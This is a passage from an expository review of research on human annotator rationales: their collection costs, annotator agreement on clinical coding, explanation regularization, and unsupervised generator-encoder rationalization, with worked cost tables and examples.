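The first figures understate how consistent the coders were. If a chart mentioned asthma on two pages and each coder highlighted a different mention, this counted as a disagreement. Some coders also included optional codes for symptoms and external causes of injury that others left out. But one of the professional-fee coders lacked experience, which is a real source of error.

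The second figures may make the annotators look more consistent than they were in the rest of the project. Two people who have discussed a chart and accepted a supervisor's decisions will naturally agree about it. Three new charts would have been a better test, as when Lehman and colleagues gave their doctors new questions after the feedback. Later users can easily miss this. Motzfeldt and colleagues, for example, describe MDACE's agreement as high and cite only the figures from after the review.

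#### What the free labels were worth

The project's inpatient coders found support for only 2,370 (45%) of the 5,250 original codes that MIMIC-III listed for their charts, and the professional-fee coders confirmed 44%. More than a third of the hospital stays had no notes from operations, which explains about a third of the unconfirmed inpatient codes. Coding rules had also changed, but Cheng and colleagues could not check how much this mattered because they did not know how the original coders had worked.

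A model trained on such labels may learn to predict codes that nothing in its input supports. Collecting rationales is one way to find these labels, so part of the money spent on them goes to checking data that had seemed free.

Even the professional coders made errors. They sometimes highlighted only "effusions" when the correct evidence was "bilateral pleural effusions" (fluid around both lungs). The annotation software also could not join separate phrases into one piece of evidence, so some marks include unrelated words and others are incomplete. Cheng and colleagues corrected what they could. Because the hospital notes are confidential, they published only the positions of the marks, with software that lets licensed users match them to the text.

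### Why marking all the evidence costs more

The two teams had different instructions. The inpatient team stopped when it had enough evidence for a code, as coders normally do, while the professional-fee team tried to mark all of it. The inpatient team marked an average of 13 passages per chart, and the professional-fee team marked 107. If all four coders worked full time for the two months, at 160 hours a month, the inpatient team spent about two hours on each chart and the professional-fee team about twelve.

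The professional-fee team also assigned more codes and included the inexperienced coder, so instructions do not explain the whole difference. But Cheng and colleagues say the team finished so few charts because complete marking takes longer.

Annotators spend part of the extra time reading. Suppose an article contains k randomly placed passages, any one of which answers the question. On average, the first appears 1/(k + 1) of the way through. With three passages, an annotator who needs only one can stop after about a quarter of the article, while one who needs all three has to read to the end. Asking for only one passage saves medical coders less time, because they must look for every condition and so read most of the chart either way.

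Annotators also have more to mark and more borderline cases to consider. A phrase too weak to support a code by itself may still belong in a complete set. In ERASER's clinical-trial articles, the original annotators marked about 1.4% of the text, while annotators who marked all the evidence in a different set of articles highlighted 4.5%. For film reviews, the share rose from about 7.5% to 19.1%.

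Evidence Inference allows a rough comparison of the time it takes to mark enough evidence and to mark all of it. At 2.54 minutes per question, a doctor could answer four questions about an article and mark enough evidence for each in about 10 minutes. Marking all the evidence took 31 minutes per article, even though most of those articles had only one or two questions.

The cheaper method is often good enough for training, but incomplete marks make tests unfair. Cheng and colleagues tried to reduce this problem without paying for more marks, by giving the model credit for highlighting the coder's marked words anywhere they appeared in the chart. This raised their best model's score from 43.0 to 56.8 out of 100 without any change to the model. However, this way of scoring can reward mistakes. For instance, "hr" may mean "heart rate" in one place and "hour" in another. It also gives no credit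 for unmarked evidence that is worded differently.

Cheng and colleagues concede that the professional-fee team, which tried to mark all the evidence, may have found only most of it in the longest records.

### When rationales take almost no extra time

In *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues reported an experiment that seems to contradict the evidence for all these costs. They asked workers on Mechanical Turk to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search, such as one for dogs to adopt. Some workers gave only a judgment, while others also had to copy two or three sentences from the page to support it.

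The researchers expected the task that required a rationale to take twice as long as the one that didn't, and paid twice as much for it in a pilot. But workers who had completed at least 20 tasks needed almost the same time for both, so in the main experiment the researchers paid five cents for each task. Experienced workers took an average of 27 seconds without a rationale and 29 seconds with one.

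Workers also judged more accurately when they had to give a rationale. A single worker was right 80% of the time with one and 65% without. The researchers calculated this without using the copied sentences, so the improvement came from having to provide them. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that workers thought more carefully and were less tempted to guess. A majority vote of three workers who gave rationales was right almost 90% of the time and cost 15 cents, while five workers without rationales reached about 86% for 25 cents.

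Rationales also made the work easier to check. In another version of the task, a second worker saw the first worker's judgment and quotation and could change the judgment. These reviewers corrected 82% of the errors and introduced no new ones.

The two-second difference applies only to practised workers. Newcomers were slower, and their times fell more gradually when they had to give rationales. Only 8% of the workers completed 20 tasks, although this group supplied about half of the judgments. The researchers showed that these workers did speed up with practice. But people chose whether to continue, and those who found the copying tedious may have left, which would make the extra time look smaller.

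*Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the experiment, discusses why Zaidan and colleagues had earlier found that rationales doubled the annotation time for film reviews. The film-review annotators had to highlight several phrases per review, while the web workers copied one short excerpt. The film-review annotators were also one of that study's researchers and two students, who may have taken more care.

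Some of the benefits may not be reliable either. McDonnell and colleagues had raised accuracy to 96% by discarding judgments whose quotations differed from those of other workers. The team then collected about 25,000 more judgments for *Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018), and the same method reduced accuracy. Kutlu and colleagues say the differences need further analysis and warn that their experiment covered only one kind of task.

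#### Whether this applies to medical records

The web workers had to read each page anyway, because they were supplying the label. Let r be the time it takes to read a document and decide on the label, and m the extra time it takes to mark the evidence. Then:

- if the annotator is already being paid to supply the label, the rationale costs m
- if the label already exists, the rationale costs r + m

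For the web pages, the reading time r was 27 seconds and the marking time m was 2 seconds. If the relevance labels had already existed, each rationale would have taken the full 29 seconds to collect instead of an extra 2, because an annotator would have had to read the page again.

The low value of m also depended on the task, because workers needed only one short excerpt and had usually just read it. Marking all the evidence removes both advantages. Some answers have no obvious excerpt to mark. A sentence about adopting dogs shows that a page is relevant, but no single sentence shows that a page is irrelevant, since the useful part could be elsewhere. Several workers wrote "N/A" in such cases. A doctor who concludes that a patient does not have pneumonia may face the same difficulty, unless the note explicitly rules it out.

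Hospitals might still collect rationales in little extra time by asking coders to save the evidence when they first assign a code. Motzfeldt and colleagues cite an estimate that a professional takes about 30 minutes to code an inpatient case. The table shows the extra hours needed for 50,000 cases if marking the evidence adds 7% to this time, as it did for experienced web workers, or doubles it, as it did for the film reviews. No one has tested this with medical coders, so these are only two possible values.

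| When coders mark the evidence | Marking adds 7% | Marking doubles the time |
|---|---|---|
| While they assign the codes | 1,900 hours | 25,000 hours |
| Later, after rereading and recoding the chart | 26,900 hours | 50,000 hours |

In both columns, marking the evidence during coding saves 25,000 hours of rereading. The hospital can save this time only on new cases, because marking the evidence in charts it has already coded means rereading them.

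## Do human rationales repay the cost of collecting them?

Training a model on human rationales may improve its predictions, its explanations, or both. Either benefit could justify the cost of collecting the rationales, but each needs its own evidence, because a model can improve in one way without improving in the other.

*Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) made the original case that rationales can improve predictions. A label gives a learning algorithm the right answer for a text but doesn't show which of its hundreds of words are responsible for that answer, so the algorithm has to find them by comparing many examples. Zaidan and colleagues reasoned that the algorithm would need fewer examples if a person pointed out those words.

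### Learning from deleted phrases

The researchers used 2,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative. One researcher highlighted phrases that supported the known label in 1,800 of them, about 8.6 per review. The team kept the other 200 for testing. Its guidelines asked annotators to highlight enough phrases to make a convincing case, but not to go back over a paragraph in search of more. The highlighted phrases are therefore closer to sufficient rationales than to comprehensive ones.

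The classifier was a simple one. It gave each word a weight, added up the weights of the words that appeared in a review, and called the review positive if the total was high enough. The rationales entered the training in three steps:

1. An annotator highlights the phrases that support the label.
2. For each phrase, software makes a copy of the review with that phrase deleted. This copy is a contrast document.
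3. Training pushes the classifier to be surer of the original than of the contrast document, by at least a set margin.

Let x be the original review, v the contrast document and w the word weights, so that w·x and w·v are their total scores. Let y be +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and let µ be the margin. The constraint is:

y × (w·x − w·v) ≥ µ

Suppose a positive review contains the phrase "the romance was enchanting". The review scores 1.4 and a copy without the phrase scores 1.3. The difference of 0.1 is below the required margin of 0.5, so training has to change some weights. The classifier only records whether a word appears, and "the" and "was" also appear elsewhere in the review. Deleting the phrase therefore removes only "romance" and "enchanting" from the classifier's input, so the algorithm has just two weights to raise. Because some highlighted phrases are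 misleading, training penalizes a missed margin rather than forbidding it, and the researchers tuned the size of the penalty.

The constraint resembles the comprehensiveness measure in ERASER, but here training requires the fall in confidence instead of only measuring it.

With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. The table shows what happened when only some of the reviews had rationales.

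| Training reviews | No rationales | Rationales on half | Rationales on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 86.9% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| 1,600 | 88.5% | 91.7% | 92.2% |

Most of the benefit came from the first half of the rationales. Keeping a random share of the phrases in every review worked about as well as keeping all the phrases in some reviews. An annotator who misses some of the evidence may therefore be good enough for this purpose.

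Zaidan and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on altered reviews. Removing the highlighted phrases lowered accuracy, but training on the highlighted phrases alone lowered it even more, so the unmarked text evidently contained useful evidence too.

One researcher's highlighting style could have been unusually helpful. Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, collected rationales from new annotators and used a different method, which fits word weights to both the labels and the highlights. It also learns each annotator's habits, such as including nearby words to avoid ending a highlight mid-phrase. Accuracy improved significantly with each annotator's rationales, and the new method made better use of them than deleting the highlighted phrases had.

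### When rationales are cheaper than more labels

Zaidan and colleagues timed four annotators, two researchers and two paid students, on three tasks of 50 reviews each: giving only a label, marking rationales for a label they already had, and doing both. Between 76% and 91% of each person's rationales overlapped with someone else's. Occasionally two people used the same words to support opposite labels, as with a remark that a film "all comes together" despite "its numerous flaws".

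Labelling and marking rationales together took three of the annotators 1.6 to 2.4 times as long as labelling alone, and took the fourth 4.5 times as long. Zaidan and Eisner later described this as only doubling the time and judged that the benefit justified it. Whether it does depends on what else the annotators could have done with the extra time.

One alternative is to label more reviews. A classifier trained on 800 reviews, half of them with rationales, reached 89.2%. A classifier trained on 1,600 labels alone reached 88.5%. Let the time for one label be 1 unit and the time for a label with a rationale be k units. Then:

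- 800 reviews, half with rationales, take 400 + 400k units
- 1,600 labels take 1,600 units
- the rationales are the cheaper option if 400 + 400k < 1,600, which means k < 3

The next table applies this to the four annotators, using their measured speeds.

| Annotator | Minutes per label | k | Hours for 1,600 labels | Hours for 800 reviews, half with rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First student | 1.04 | 1.6 | 27.7 | 17.9 |
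| Second student | 0.46 | 4.5 | 12.3 | 16.9 |
| First researcher | 0.61 | 1.9 | 16.3 | 11.9 |
| Second researcher | 1.73 | 2.4 | 46.1 | 39.1 |

The second student would have done better to label more reviews instead of highlighting phrases. This student spent less time on each phrase than the first student did, but the ratio was high because labelling a review took under half a minute. Collecting rationales is a poor use of time when an annotator can see the answer at a glance.

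Marking all 800 reviews would take 800 × k units, which is fewer than 1,600 labels would take only if k is below 2. It would also add only 0.1 points of accuracy, so collecting rationales for more than half the reviews was not worthwhile on this task.

The break-even point is imprecise. On 200 test reviews, the gap between 89.2% and 88.5% is only one or two reviews, so the two options are best treated as equally accurate, even though the researchers averaged the results over nine overlapping training sets. If the version with rationales were actually slightly worse, k would have to be lower than 3. The calculation also combines one person's rationales with other people's speeds, because the researchers did not report how long the main annotator took.

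A more important assumption is that someone has to pay for the labels. A hospital that already has billing codes gets its 1,600 labels for free, so all the time spent on rationales is extra. It has to decide whether a rise from 88.5% to 91.7% is worth marking 800 texts. When the four annotators already had the label, they took about 1 to 2.6 minutes to mark a film review, so 800 reviews would take between 13 and 34 hours. Marking a clinical-trial article in full took 31 minutes, so 800 articles would take over 400 hours.

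Even free labels eventually stop helping much. Going from 800 to 1,600 reviews without rationales added 1.6 points, while including rationales for half of the 1,600 added 3.2. Zaidan and colleagues suggest that rationales can still help once more labels do not, though they did not show that the gain from rationales was significantly larger.

### Explanation regularization

A neural network does not have one weight per word, so later researchers needed another way to use the marks. Most of them train the network with two errors to reduce instead of one:

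total loss = label loss + λ × explanation loss

The label loss is high when the model gives the wrong answer, and the explanation loss is high when the model's importance scores for the words differ from the human marks. λ sets how much the explanation loss counts. This method, called explanation regularization, is a form of supervised rationalization.

The table shows how to calculate an explanation loss for four words from the fictional pneumonia note, using made-up scores. Here the loss is the average gap between each word's mark and its score.

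| Word | Doctor's mark | Model's score early in training | Model's score later |
|---|---|---|---|
| fever | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| consolidation | 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Northside | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| referred | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average gap | | 0.625 | 0.125 |

The model needs the doctor's marks only during training. Researchers hope that a model that has learned to rely on "consolidation" instead of the clinic's name will still work at another hospital, so they test these models on unfamiliar data as well as on data like the training set.

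Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) compared 18 versions of the method in *ER-TEST*. They trained a language model to judge whether short snippets of film reviews were positive or negative, then tested it on more snippets, on Amazon and Yelp reviews, and on longer film reviews. No version was significantly more accurate on the snippets than the same model trained without rationales, but several were significantly more accurate on the kinds of review the model had not been trained on.

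*Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) later reported a similar experiment with the same type of model and the same training snippets. Ferreira and colleagues trained each version 15 times, compared with three times for Joshi and colleagues. The table compares results for one version that both teams tested. Joshi and colleagues measured accuracy, while Ferreira and colleagues measured macro F1, which is close to accuracy when positive and negative reviews are about equally common.

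| Test data | Joshi and colleagues: without → with rationales | Ferreira and colleagues: without → with rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Snippets (familiar) | 94.2 → 93.9 | 94.4 → 94.3 |
| Yelp reviews | 92.1 → 94.8 | 94.4 → 95.1 |
| Long film reviews | 89.8 → 96.2 | 91.0 → 93.1 |

Both teams found gains only on unfamiliar data, but the gain on long film reviews shrank from 6.4 points to 2.1 with more training runs. Models trained without rationales vary a lot from run to run on this test, and with three runs a single bad one can pull down the average. Ferreira and colleagues think one benefit of explanation regularization is that it produces fewer bad runs.

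The choice of version also matters. One of the 18 scored only 74.7% on the long film reviews, well below the model without rationales. It scored about the same as the others on the familiar snippets, so a developer without unfamiliar test data would not have detected the problem.

#### Cheaper sources of rationales

Joshi and colleagues also tried replacing the rationale for each snippet with a general list of words that express feelings, which software marked wherever they appeared. On long film reviews, one version of the model reached 95.8% with the word list and 95.5% with the individual rationales. The word list did less well on hand-built tests of specific language skills, such as handling negation. A hospital could draw up a similar list of findings that suggest pneumonia, but the software would also mark "consolidation" in "no consolidation".

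Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) explain in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* that even the individual rationales come from an older dataset in which people had labelled the phrases of each snippet. Researchers converted those labels into word-level marks. The gains therefore show what word-level hints can do, but nobody had to pay an annotator to highlight reasons in these snippets.

Another way to save money is to mark fewer examples. Accuracy on long film reviews was 96.5% with rationales on 5% of the snippets, which were chosen by how the model had scored their words. It was 93.5% with rationales on 50% and 95.5% with rationales on all of them. Having ten times as many rationales probably didn't make the model worse, so chance may explain much of this pattern. In the tests of language skills, only the model with all the rationales beat the model with none.

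### Labels and rationales at equal cost

ER-TEST also includes the most direct comparison of what an hour of labelling and an hour of annotating rationales each produce. Joshi and colleagues had 178 Mechanical Turk workers annotate the same 200 snippets. On average, a label took 141 seconds, a rationale took 110 seconds when the worker already had the label, and both together took 263 seconds.

Labelling and marking the evidence together took 1.9 times as long as labelling alone, which is within the break-even limit of 3 from the film reviews. But it took slightly longer than the 251 seconds the two jobs would take separately. Workers saved no time by combining them, although all four of the earlier film-review annotators had. The times are surprisingly long and may include breaks, since all four of those annotators labelled an entire review in less time than these workers spent on a snippet.

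The researchers then imagined a developer who has 1,000 labelled snippets and some extra annotation time. The developer can label new snippets, add rationales to the existing ones, or add new snippets with both. Twenty-four hours of work would produce 615 labels, 783 rationales, or 328 snippets with both.

On unfamiliar reviews, the researchers report that 30 minutes of adding rationales helped about as much as 24 hours of adding new labels or of annotating new snippets with both labels and rationales. They conclude that adding rationales is the best use of a small budget, though the alternatives did better with larger budgets.

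Their results on a harder test suggest more caution. The model has to correctly judge both a film review and versions of it edited to change its meaning. The table gives the percentage of reviews for which the model got every version right, which was 71.8% with no extra annotation.

| Extra time | New labels | Rationales for existing labels | New snippets with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 68.2 | 73.8 | 65.0 |
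| 30 minutes | 68.7 | 72.2 | 65.2 |
| 24 hours | 71.6 | 73.4 | 70.7 |
| 48 hours | 77.1 | 73.4 | 78.7 |

Ten minutes of labelling adds four new snippets to 1,000 examples. That should hardly change a model, yet the score fell by 3.6 points, so differences of this size can be noise. On this test, 30 minutes of rationales matched 24 hours of labels only because neither changed the score much.

The 48-hour comparison is also flawed because the developer had only 1,000 snippets to mark, while 48 hours would in theory produce 1,556 rationales. The score for rationales is exactly the same as at 24 hours. The experiment therefore does not clearly show what spending a lot of time on rationales would achieve.

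The middle column is the relevant one for an organisation with free labels. The gains there are small at best and don't grow with the time spent.

### Other tasks and models

Most of these results concern reviews, where the evidence is often a single emotional word. Kamp and colleagues tested explanation regularization more broadly. They created 14 tasks from six datasets and trained four small language models on each task. The tasks included detecting hate speech, recognising arguments and finding names of people and places. Average performance improved on 6 to 8 of the 14 tasks, depending on the model. In total, it improved in 27 of the 56 combinations of task and model, or about half, which is roughly what one would expect if the rationales made no difference.

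For BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, five of the six improvements held up when the researchers allowed for variation between runs, but none of the six did for GPT-Neo. These checks are rough because the researchers ran each combination only three times.

Rationales again helped most on unfamiliar data. They improved BERT's score by 14% when it had to recognise arguments about topics that were not in its training data, compared with 1% on familiar topics. Pythia and GPT-Neo, the two models that read text only from left to right, did not benefit on either kind of topic.

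The sufficiency score measures how well rationales support the answer on their own. Kamp and colleagues found no significant link between a dataset's sufficiency scores and the improvement from training on its rationales. A developer therefore can't rely on the scores to decide in advance which rationales are worth buying, and would have to pay for a small batch and test it.

On hate speech, keeping every word that any annotator had marked mostly worked better than keeping only the words that all of them had marked. Paying for a second annotator may therefore add useful evidence, even where the annotators disagree.

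All four models have between 110 and 160 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Larger models are pretrained on far more text, so they may already be able to identify which words matter for a task. If so, human rationales would add less, but these experiments did not test that.

### More convincing explanations

The evidence that human rationales make explanations more convincing is stronger. In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) tested three neural networks on the film reviews of Zaidan and colleagues. The first gave all sentences equal weight and classified 86.0% of the test reviews correctly. The second learned on its own how much weight to give each sentence and reached 88.5%. The third learned these weights from the human rationales and reached 90.0%. The last two differ by only three of the 200 test reviews.

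Workers on Mechanical Turk then saw two copies of a review along with the correct label. Each copy had highlights on the three sentences that one of the last two networks weighted most, and the workers chose the highlights that better supported the label. They preferred the highlights from the network trained on rationales for 43% of the reviews and those from the other network for 20%, and judged them equal for 36%. In one positive review, the network trained on rationales gave the most weight to "the performances are absolutely breathtaking", while the other network gave the most to a sentence of plot description about New York society.

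These judgments measure plausibility. The workers knew the right answer and considered which sentences supported it, but they had no information about what either network relied on.

Strout and colleagues used only the 166 reviews that both networks had classified correctly. On reviews that both got wrong, the network trained on rationales tended to highlight sentences that supported the wrong answer, while the other network more often highlighted sentences that supported the right one. They warn that there were too few cases to draw a firm conclusion. If the pattern is real, training on human rationales makes mistakes harder to spot, much as the written explanations in the dermatology experiment made lay people more likely to accept wrong diagnoses.

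### Plausible without being faithful

Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, say that training on human rationales makes explanations more plausible and more faithful. They trained BERT to classify about 20,000 social media posts as normal, offensive or hateful, and pushed its attention weights towards the words people had marked. The table compares this model with BERT trained on the labels alone.

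| Measure | Labels alone | Labels and rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| Match with human rationales | 0.130 | 0.539 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.447 | 0.417 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.057 | −0.013 |

The match with human rationales is four times as high, while accuracy is almost unchanged. Sufficiency improved but comprehensiveness got slightly worse, so the evidence on faithfulness is mixed. In a second experiment, on Portuguese posts, the new model's attention scored 0.454 on comprehensiveness, while LIME explanations of a model with the same starting point but no rationale training scored 0.909.

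The training adjusted a single attention head, one of 144 components in BERT that each produce their own attention weights. Eilertsen and colleagues tried all 12 heads in one layer and found that any of them could learn to match the human marks about equally well, with little effect on accuracy. This is a further reason for doubt, because it suggests that the marks may have little to do with how the model reaches its answers. Eilertsen and colleagues take the same result as a sign that the method is robust.

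Ferreira and colleagues tested this suspicion. They trained models so that the attention weights in the last layer matched human marks, then examined the same models with other methods of scoring words. If a model had learned to rely on the marked words, the other methods should have detected it.

They used AUC to measure how well each method's scores separated marked words from unmarked ones, where 50 is chance. The AUC for last-layer attention rose from 35.6 to 78.6. For DecompX, which tracks each word's contribution through all the layers, it rose only from 57.5 to 57.8. Most other methods also barely changed.

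The researchers conclude that the model "hacks" the explanation loss. By the last layer, a neural network has mixed information from the whole text into each word's position, so it can direct its attention to the marked words there while earlier layers still use the unmarked ones. In the pneumonia example, the heat map could highlight "consolidation" while the model still based its answer on "Northside Clinic".

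Ferreira and colleagues then made this kind of evasion harder by scoring words with a method that combines attention across all layers and by requiring the explanation loss to stay below a strict limit. The last row of the table shows the result.

| Training | Match, last-layer attention | Match, DecompX | Score on familiar snippets | Score on long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 35.6 | 57.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 |
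| Rationales, last layer only | 78.6 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 93.1 |
| Rationales, all layers, strict limit | 63.2 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 89.6 |

With the strict limit, the model relied more on the marked words according to every method tested, but its predictions got worse on both familiar and unfamiliar reviews. The same kind of limit with a different scoring method cut the score on long film reviews to 75.8, even though the DecompX match rose only to 64.8.

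This also casts doubt on the usual explanation for the gains on unfamiliar data, that the model learns to rely on the words humans marked. The model that improved on long film reviews was the one that had not come to rely on those words. Across training runs, models that matched the human marks more closely did not score better. The extra loss seems to help, but apparently for some other reason. Training a model on randomly placed marks would show whether human judgment about which words to mark matters at all.

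Ferreira and colleagues studied one type of model on one task, and their scoring methods are approximations. Still, several different methods gave similar results, and the drop in accuracy fits Zaidan and colleagues' 2007 finding that models trained on the highlighted phrases alone performed poorly. A model that has to ignore the unmarked text loses the evidence in it.

The contrast documents of 2007 required the classifier to use the marked phrases but left it free to use everything else, whereas explanation regularization usually treats unmarked words as unimportant. If a medical coder stopped after marking the X-ray finding, the extra loss term in explanation regularization would penalise the model for also using the cough. Contrast documents may therefore be better suited to incomplete marks, which are much cheaper to collect.

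The older approach also changed how the classifier behaved when a phrase was missing, rather than changing a separate set of importance scores. A classifier that adds up word weights has no hidden layers where other reasons could survive. A neural network can also be trained on contrast documents, and its answers would then have to depend on the marked phrases by at least the margin, but it could still rely on the clinic's name as well.

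## Can a model learn to give rationales without rationale labels?

Unsupervised rationalization trains on labels alone, so nobody has to mark the evidence in each text. Lei and colleagues started this line of research by training two neural networks together. One network, the generator, selects words from the text, and the other, the encoder, predicts the label from those words alone. The generator is rewarded for a selection only if the encoder can predict well from it.

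### How the generator and encoder learn

The generator reads the whole text and gives each word a probability of selection. During training, the system draws a selection at random from these probabilities, so a word with a probability of 0.9 is included nine times out of ten. The encoder receives the selected words and predicts a rating, which Lei and colleagues rescaled from 0–5 stars to 0–1. Every selection then has a cost:

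cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (selected words) + λ₂ × (breaks)

The first term penalises wrong predictions, the second penalises long selections, and the third penalises breaks, which favours phrases over scattered words. A break is any point where a selected word stands next to an unselected one, so a phrase in the middle of a review has two. The researchers set λ₂ to twice λ₁.

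In one of the paper's examples, a reviewer gave a beer five stars for its look. The 62-word review calls the beer "delicious", mentions a "very pleasant ruby red-amber color" and a "relatively brilliant finish", then describes the aroma. The table shows the cost of four possible selections, with the five-star rating represented as 1. The predictions are made up, but λ₁ = 0.0003 is one of the values used in the experiments.

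| Selection | Prediction | Squared error | Word penalty | Break penalty | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" | 0.97 | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.0012 | 0.0039 |
| "pleasant", "red-amber", "brilliant" | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.0009 | 0.0036 | 0.0070 |
| The whole review | 0.98 | 0.0004 | 0.0186 | 0 | 0.0190 |
| "delicious" | 0.85 | 0.0225 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 | 0.0240 |

The phrase about colour has the lowest loss, and the researchers also consider it the correct rationale. The whole review gives a slightly better prediction, but the penalty for its length outweighs that gain.

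Neural networks normally learn through many small adjustments, each in the direction that lowers the cost. This doesn't work directly for the generator because a word is either in the selection or out of it, with nothing in between. Averaging the cost over every possible selection would get round the problem, but a 62-word review has 2⁶² of them, or about 4.6 quintillion. Lei and colleagues therefore draw a few selections and estimate the direction from those:

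gradient of the average cost = average of (cost of a selection × gradient of its log-probability)

In effect, training lowers the probability of each sampled selection in proportion to its loss. The loss for "delicious" is about six times the loss for the colour phrase, so training lowers the probability of "delicious" about six times as strongly, and the colour phrase becomes more likely to be selected. The encoder learns in the ordinary way from the same samples.

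Estimates from a few random selections are noisy, which makes training unstable. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) avoids them. For each word, the system draws a number k between 0 and 1, stretches it to −0.1 + 1.2k, and then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. A k of 0.05 becomes −0.04 and then 0, which removes the word, while a k of 0.95 becomes 1.04 and then 1, which keeps it. A k of 0.5 stays at 0.5, and the encoder receives a weakened version of the word. Small changes in the generator cause small changes in the selection, so ordinary training works. Developers can also set the share of text they want selected, instead of adjusting the penalties until the length looks right.

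### Results on beer reviews

Lei and colleagues tested the selections on the 994 reviews in which people had marked which aspect of the beer each sentence covers. The table shows precision, the percentage of selected words that came from sentences about the right aspect. Every method selected 13% or 14% of the text for appearance and 7% each for smell and palate.

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
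|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, highest-weighted words | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Attention, highest-weighted words | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Generator, each word selected independently | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| Generator, each choice depends on earlier ones | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

The generator did best on every aspect, though about one in five of the words it selected for palate came from sentences about something else. Bastings and colleagues later raised precision on palate to 89.8% and reached 98.1% on appearance and 96.8% on smell.

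A selection can score well without justifying the rating. For example, the sentence that praises the beer's colour also mentions "a limited amount of carbonation". If the generator had selected that phrase to explain five stars for appearance, it would have scored 100%.

The encoder predicted nearly as well from a small part of the text as from the full text, which gave a typical error of about half a star. On the software forum, where the task was to find similar questions, selecting about 12% of the words worked slightly better than using the full body of the question (54.6 against 53.0 on a 100-point ranking score). Using only the question's title scored higher than both, at 60.0.

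The researchers used no human annotations in training, but needed them to discover that the method worked less well for palate. A hospital that trained such a model on billing codes alone would not know how good the model's rationales were until someone marked the evidence in some of the hospital's records.

### How joint training goes wrong

Training rewards the generator for any selection that helps the encoder, even a meaningless one. Suppose the generator selects a full stop from notes about pneumonia and a comma from all other notes. The encoder can learn this code and make perfect predictions. The generator has then made the diagnosis itself, but how it did so is hidden because the "rationale" only encodes the answer.

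*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) describes a fix that Yu and colleagues proposed in 2019. A third network tries to predict the label from the words that the generator left out, and training penalises the generator if this network succeeds. If the generator selects only a full stop, the third network still sees "consolidation" and can predict pneumonia. To avoid the penalty, the generator has to select all the evidence, which makes the rationale more comprehensive. But it could also select a full stop that signals the label, and the encoder could still rely on that.

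The two networks can also settle on a poor choice early in training. Suppose the generator starts by selecting "cough", and the encoder learns that a cough means a 70% chance of pneumonia. The generator then selects "consolidation", a much better clue, but the encoder has never received that word and outputs 50%. For a patient with pneumonia, the squared error is 0.09 with "cough" and 0.25 with "consolidation", so training steers the generator back to "cough". The encoder never gets the training on "consolidation" that might have raised its output to 95% and cut the error to 0.0025. Yu and colleagues called this interlocking in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021). They added a predictor that receives every word, weighted by how strongly the generator favours it, so it gets some information about "consolidation" even while the generator favours "cough".

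Jain and colleagues avoided joint training in 2020. Dai and Goebel explain that Jain's team trained an ordinary model on the full text and took the words it scored highest, for example by attention. The team then trained the generator and the encoder separately, using those words as if they were human rationales. This prevents interlocking, but the rationales can only be as good as the scores, and attention often scores punctuation highly.

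Researchers are still working on interlocking. Ruggeri and Signorelli (2025), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, argue that earlier fixes reduce it without eliminating it, and they replace the usual joint training with a genetic search. *Learnable Game-theoretic Policy Optimization for Data-centric Self-explanation Rationalization* (2025) attributes interlocking to generators that stop trying new selections once the predictions are correct, and intervenes during training to keep them exploring.

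Dai and Goebel found that learning selection and prediction at once harms the performance of small networks most. They let a large model learn both tasks first, then trained smaller ones to imitate its selections and predictions. On film reviews, with about 10% of the words selected, this raised the accuracy of a small version of BERT from 88.1% to 90.6%, compared with 88.9% when it used the full text. They expect imitation to make covert codes less likely, since the small model has less freedom in what it selects. Imitation would also pass on any flaws in the large model, so they recommend validating the large model's rationales first.

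#### Misleading cues in the data

Even if the two networks work together perfectly, they may use a cue that predicts the label for the wrong reason, such as the name of the Northside Clinic. The beer reviews had this problem because the ratings for different aspects are correlated, at 63.5% on average. A beer that tastes good usually gets a good score for its look, so "delicious" helps predict both scores.

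Lei and colleagues dealt with this before training. For each aspect, they picked 80,000 to 90,000 reviews in which the other ratings were poor predictors of that aspect's rating. They left out taste because its rating remained too closely tied to the overall score. They could select reviews this way only because every reviewer had rated the aspects separately. A hospital could balance its data in the same way only if it already suspected which cue was misleading, such as the clinic's name.

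Invariant rationalization, a method Chang and colleagues published in 2020, looks for words whose link to the label stays the same across settings. If the clinic's name predicted pneumonia in one region but not in another, the method would favour the word "consolidation" instead. It would not help with a misleading cue that predicted the label in every setting.

### Spurious correlations in clean data

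*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, ICML 2025) shows that joint training can create new misleading cues even if every existing one has been removed from the data.

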